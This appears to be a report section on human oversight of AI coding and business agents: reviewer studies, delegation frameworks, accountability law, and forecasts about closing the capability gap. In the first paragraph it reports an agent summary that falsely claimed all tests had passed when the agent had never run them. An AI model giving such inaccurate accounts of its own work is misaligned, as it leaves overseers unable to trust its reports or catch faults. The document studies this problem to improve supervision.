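Software might direct people to what matters when they can't read everything. The most common aid is the summary an agent writes when it finishes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such summaries with the logs of more than 5,000 coding sessions and found that they mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but a sparse one gave little warning of trouble, because summaries were only slightly less complete when the developer later had to correct the work. Some were also wrong. In one, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them.

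Hossain and colleagues tested whether it helps to link a warning to the evidence behind it. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 agent actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four displays. The fourth display held the same facts as the third, but it stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence and linked that sentence to the relevant log entries.

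| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

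People found more faults with better displays, and they weren't simply refusing everything, because legitimate approvals fell only slightly. Most of the improvement came from seeing the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and the history. The further gain from linked evidence is uncertain, with an interval running from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The linked display also did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several files. The experiment assumed that the stated effect was always correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to determine the effect, it detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

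Other trials show that help can increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. The final display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. The researchers had first compared three ways to summarise an agent's work. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements, fewer with links to sources, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process. A flowchart may reassure people that the method was sensible and distract them from whether the agent carried it out properly.

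Tests that pass can reassure people in the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the supplied tests didn't catch. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of agents did no better than others, which is a reason to doubt that such experience alone makes someone a good supervisor.

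A visible failure made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught half of the hidden faults that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of eleven when one correct task came in between. The sample is tiny, but a company may need to remind its reviewers often that the agent can be wrong.

Written critiques of an agent's work may be more useful than summaries of it, because they point to possible faults. *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI paper, reported that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in short summaries. A person could check those summaries against the source in minutes. A critique of a week-long project could direct the reviewer to a few minor faults and omit a serious one.

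### Matching supervision to the task

No arrangement suits every task, so a company needs a way to choose. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommend deciding how much freedom to give an agent from the characteristics of the task. Three of these matter most for supervision:

- Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result.
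- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.
- Criticality is how important the task is and how serious a failure would be.

An agent can work with considerable freedom on a task that is easy to check and undo and that little depends on. It needs narrow limits and close human oversight when the task is hard to check and undo and much depends on it. The table applies this to invoices.

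| Task | Easy to check? | Reversible? | Stakes | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming invoices by supplier | Yes | Yes | Low | Random audit |
| Enter matching invoices in the ledger | Yes, against totals | Usually | Medium | Automatic checks, plus an audit |
| Pay a $45,000 invoice | Fairly | Hardly | High | A person approves each payment |
| Redesign the approval rules | No | Partly | High | Review at every milestone |

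Tomašev and colleagues also propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which whoever delegates a task must first know how to verify the result. If the result is too subjective to check, or checking it would take too many resources, they split the task into smaller parts until each can be checked. They also set the agent's role, its limits and how often it reports, and can change these terms if circumstances change. They skip these steps for very small, safe tasks, where the overhead would outweigh the task's value.

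The proposal fits the evidence on review better than a single rule for all work would, but Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested whether it reduces errors. When a task is split, the parts may pass their own checks and still not fit together. Somebody also has to rate the task correctly at the start. Sending a file to an approved auditor, for example, looks low-risk to someone who doesn't know what is in the file.

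It is unclear how many agents one person can supervise while keeping the error rate acceptably low. Managers face a similar limit with employees, but employees can usually be held responsible for their own work. An agent can't be sued or lose a licence, so the responsibility falls on a person or a company.

### Who answers for the work?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and in judging whether a person can get credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules would probably cover an agent that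 ranks job applicants but not an ordinary invoice agent.

These duties were due to take effect from August 2026, but the EU has been moving the dates back. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites planning summaries that give 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those summaries are second-hand, so a company should confirm its deadline in the published law.

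In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised banks to manage the risk of faulty models through "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. According to the guidance, these people need the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence in the bank. The regulators wrote it for quantitative models such as credit scores, so a bank that uses agents has to check what the current rules cover. The principle still applies well to agents, because it requires reviewers to have the power to change the outcome rather than only sign off on it.

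Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a document takes responsibility for it by certifying, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by the citations. Checking that a case exists takes minutes, but it takes far more skill to notice that an otherwise accurate document leaves out the precedent that would defeat its argument.

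A named person can be responsible for an agent's work without having a realistic chance to reject it. They may not have time to review it properly. OpenAI's expert graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a professional document in GDPval, so someone signing ten similar documents a day would need about 18 hours to review them with the same care. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated work also weakens the skills that oversight depends on, so someone who starts out well qualified may become less so after a few years of only reviewing. And a manager who has to explain every delay, but never an approval, has a strong reason to sign.

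An agent's records may not show who made a decision or why. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases to test whether such records showed details like who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. A method that treated having an activity log as sufficient was too optimistic in 75% of the cases. The test doesn't show how often real companies have this problem. A company can avoid it by recording what the approver saw and which version of the work they approved.

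A company can also test whether its signatories are able to refuse. It could plant known faults in some of the work and record how many the signatory catches, how long each review takes, and what happens after a refusal. If a signatory has approved everything for a year, the company could use the planted faults to tell whether the agent's work was good enough to approve or nobody was checking it carefully.

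## Will better models close the gap on their own?

Sandboxes, staged reviews and planted faults all take money and staff time, so a company might prefer to wait for better models. Whether waiting would work depends on why agents fall short now, and people who follow AI closely disagree about that. Their explanations lead to different advice:

- The *capability view* is that agents aren't good enough yet and the gap shrinks with each release, so a company can wait.
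- The *context view* is that agents lack a full account of the goal and of how the organisation works, and no model can infer all of it, so the company has to supply the rest.
- The *checking view* is that agents will soon produce more work than people can check, so the company should invest in cheaper ways to check it.

### The case for waiting

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast agents improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast Cotra made in January, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks of the forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra's had reached a working week, near the top of Cotra's range, although METR was using longer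 tasks by then.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, less than a year away. Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts are about AI research, but if agents could run a research lab by then, they probably wouldn't still need help with a company's accounts.

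### Rebuilding whole programs

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, provides some of the best support for the capability view. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without its source code, the internet or human help. The 25 programs include tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and file compression. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program any number of times to see its output. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of these are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers in a table.

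The largest success that Epoch AI highlights is a rebuild of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to do the same work. At the $50 an hour that METR pays programmers, that would cost between $4,000 and $34,000. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so these versions don't count as solutions, though most users would never notice the difference.

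When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led by solving 56% of the tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar. Every model still failed the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Several stronger models have come out since, so 56% is probably too low for today's best. Epoch AI's current leaderboard covers only the 15 medium-sized and large programs, and its scores aren't comparable with the June figure.

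Models have probably seen the public code of many of these programs in training. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the successes, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised. One reader of the launch announcement objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions, which an agent can write one at a time. If so, a MirrorCode task is partly many short jobs, but the agent still has to design a structure that combines them, which it can't copy from the original.

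MirrorCode also removes the difficulty that matters most to the context view, because the original program, its documentation and the tests together specify precisely what to build. An agent can check what should happen when a date is missing by running the original program. The finance director has no finished invoice process for an agent to run. MirrorCode is therefore strong evidence that a project's size need not stop an agent when the goal is exact, but it provides hardly any evidence about jobs where the goal is unclear. It also doesn't test whether a person could maintain the 16,000 lines afterwards.

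Some company work has an exact goal, such as moving old software to a new system without changing what it does. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that agents and developers at Google finished a complex code migration six times as fast as a year earlier. Waiting for a better model may be reasonable for that kind of job.

### What the AI developers' own figures measure

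If better models were enough, we would expect AI developers to close the gap first. They can use new models before anyone else, and their staff know the models' weaknesses better than customers do.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1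 and 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The public part supports one half of the capability view, that models are improving quickly and may improve faster still. It gives much less support to the other half, that company work gets easier at the same pace, because the index measures scores on tasks with clear answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same reservation. Anthropic also has a gap between test scores and independent work, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of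 life".

The article *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that AI carried out 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of merge requests (much the same as pull requests) were fully autonomous, meaning that the agent finished largely by itself, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent several times or rewrote central parts by hand.

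| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| About 2×, Anthropic, autumn 2026 | How fast scores on well-specified tasks are rising, compared with an earlier period | Whether anyone could use the work as delivered |
| 75%, all of Google, 2026 | New code that AI generated and developers then reviewed | How much steering and correction it took |
| 91.3%, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Code changes that AI carried out | The same |
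| 11.9%, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Merge requests with fewer than three rounds of human instruction | How large or important the changes were |

The 88% includes both changes that an engineer steered with three short messages and changes that the engineer mostly rewrote. It also doesn't show why people stepped in. The agent may have made a mistake, it may have lacked a fact that only the engineer knew, or the engineer may have changed the plan after seeing a first version. The first reason fits the capability view and the other two fit the context view, so the figure isn't evidence for one over the other.

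Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since the term here covers AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors, and such help can be valuable without measurably speeding up the whole process. As the lab's chief, Kavukcuoglu also has commercial reasons to describe its progress generously.

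According to Huxiu, AI writes between 80% and 90% of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, about the same share as at Google DeepMind. Yet METR found that progress had roughly doubled at Anthropic, while Google found no significant speed-up. The two assessments used different methods, but they suggest that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the whole job it has taken over.

### Why models that tie on an index differ at work

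GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch staff's own tasks. Capability indexes are built from available tests, most of which have answers a program can check. Suppose an index gives 90% of its weight to checkable tests and 10% to judgment. A model that is 2 points better on the checkable tests will tie with one that is 18 points better at judgment. An employer whose work depends mostly on judgment would see a large difference between them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that every available scale measures something related to ability rather than ability itself, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal gains in what a model can do.

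Training can widen these differences. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that it is much harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. Some developers may also tune their models to benchmarks more than others do. METR raised this possibility when it added other companies' models to its analysis and the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The drop could mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

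### How much can a model work out for itself?

Defenders of the context view first point to the differences between tests and workplaces. In May 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why agents that could do hour-long tasks half the time had not automated more work, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. Timothy Lee, in Understanding AI, observes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing, which Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. In a conference talk on Conffab, the speaker says that models now write single functions better than people do, but that software engineering begins when you join a company with 35 million lines of code and have to change some of them.

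The internal figures that Ramez Naam collected are good evidence for this view. Faisal reports that they show a time horizon of about 9 minutes on real work at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, both at an 80% success rate. On MirrorCode, by contrast, Opus 4.7 nearly finished a project of at least two weeks. Succeeding once on a chosen project is a much lower standard than succeeding on 80% of whatever work arrives, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

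Naam also estimates that the gap between projected and real-world horizons has roughly tripled since June. If the projections follow METR's trend, in which horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown about 2.6-fold in those five months. Nearly all of the widening could therefore come from horizons rising on tests while horizons on real work did not change. The capability view predicts the opposite, but the figures are approximate, and staff may have given the agents harder work over the same months.

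The strict form of the context view goes too far, however. No model can infer everything a client wants, but neither can a new employee or a freelancer, and companies hire both. An agent only has to get about as close as they do, by reading the records, noticing what is missing and asking good questions. Models can get better at all of these. Although METR had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed in its November tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". Kinniment and colleagues had only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can say how fast judgment is improving.

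Even so, a better model can't open a file that the bank has locked, or follow a preference that the director hasn't formed yet.

### When production is nearly free

Catalini and colleagues argued on economic grounds that checking will become the limit, and some people at AI companies expect the same. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that agents raise for science funders. In *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, Schillings (2026) describes engineers' work moving from writing code to specifying, verifying and designing systems. This also fits the context view, since specifying is part of the work that remains for engineers.

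The logic is the same as for any process with a slow step. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

When f is one half and s is 10, the process is 1.8 times as fast. Even if s is infinite, it is only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to the growth in Anthropic's code output and concludes that research need not speed up by as much, because other work becomes the limit. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One weak assumption is that the rest of the work takes as long as before, since AI may also speed up planning and checking.

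The evidence so far is mixed on whether checking has become the bottleneck. AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and developers still review it, so review has kept up in some form. Google's figures don't show whether reviewers spend more time or look less closely. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks. A program can also check most benchmark answers at almost no cost, so a shortage of human checking would show up first in work that METR's estimate doesn't cover.

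### Does the gap close or move?

As short jobs become routine, people start to delegate longer ones. At the start of the interview in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, someone who builds software says that ideas once slightly out of reach have become feasible, and that every project now seems as if it should be more ambitious. Epoch AI's staff similarly dropped basic charts from their test and kept the harder work.

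Failure rates are a bad measure of progress if managers assign longer tasks as agents improve. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes 71% of eight-hour tasks. If the horizon rises to 64 hours and managers respond by assigning 32-hour tasks, they still see a 71% success rate, although each success now represents four times as much work.

Longer tasks also take more human time to brief and review, so a company that is short of reviewers may gain more from a better model by giving it the same jobs as before, where it will fail less often, than by giving it bigger ones. The earlier break-even example with perfect review assumed that briefing and review take 30% as long as the task. Under those assumptions, the old agent on eight-hour tasks saves about 1.4 hours for each hour people spend on briefing and review. The new agent also saves about 1.4 hours on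 32-hour tasks, but it would save about 2.1 on eight-hour tasks. Even a perfect agent would save only 2.3 hours per hour of human time unless review took less time.

### What each view predicts by the end of 2028

| What to watch | Capability view | Context view | Checking view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on a company's own work | Catch up with those on public tests | Stay far shorter unless the company supplies more context | Catch up, but companies can't use all of the output |
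| The benefit of a briefing from an experienced employee | Shrinks with each release | Stays large | Matters less than cheaper checks |
| Google DeepMind's 88% | Falls to a small minority of changes | Falls mainly where the change is fully specified | Falls, while changes wait longer for review |
| Where staff spend the time they save | On other work | On writing briefs and answering agents' questions | On reviewing and building automatic checks |

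Mathematics and coding provide little evidence for deciding between the context view and the checking view, because their goals are often exact and their results are often easy to check. Jobs with only one of these features would be more informative. For example, a client may be unable to describe the logo they want but can reject twenty candidates in a minute. Agents should soon design logos well if checking is the main limit, but they should keep missing what the client has in mind if context is. A machine part that has to last thirty years is the reverse case, because the goal is easy to state but nobody can fully confirm the result for decades.

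A company can run its own version of this comparison by keeping twenty finished jobs, giving them to each new model with and without a briefing from someone who knows the work, and recording how many results that person accepts and how long the review takes. If acceptance rises steadily without the briefing, better models are closing the gap on their own. If it rises only with the briefing, the company needs to write down more of what its staff know. If it rises both ways but the department finishes no more work than before, the most likely cause is the time spent on review.
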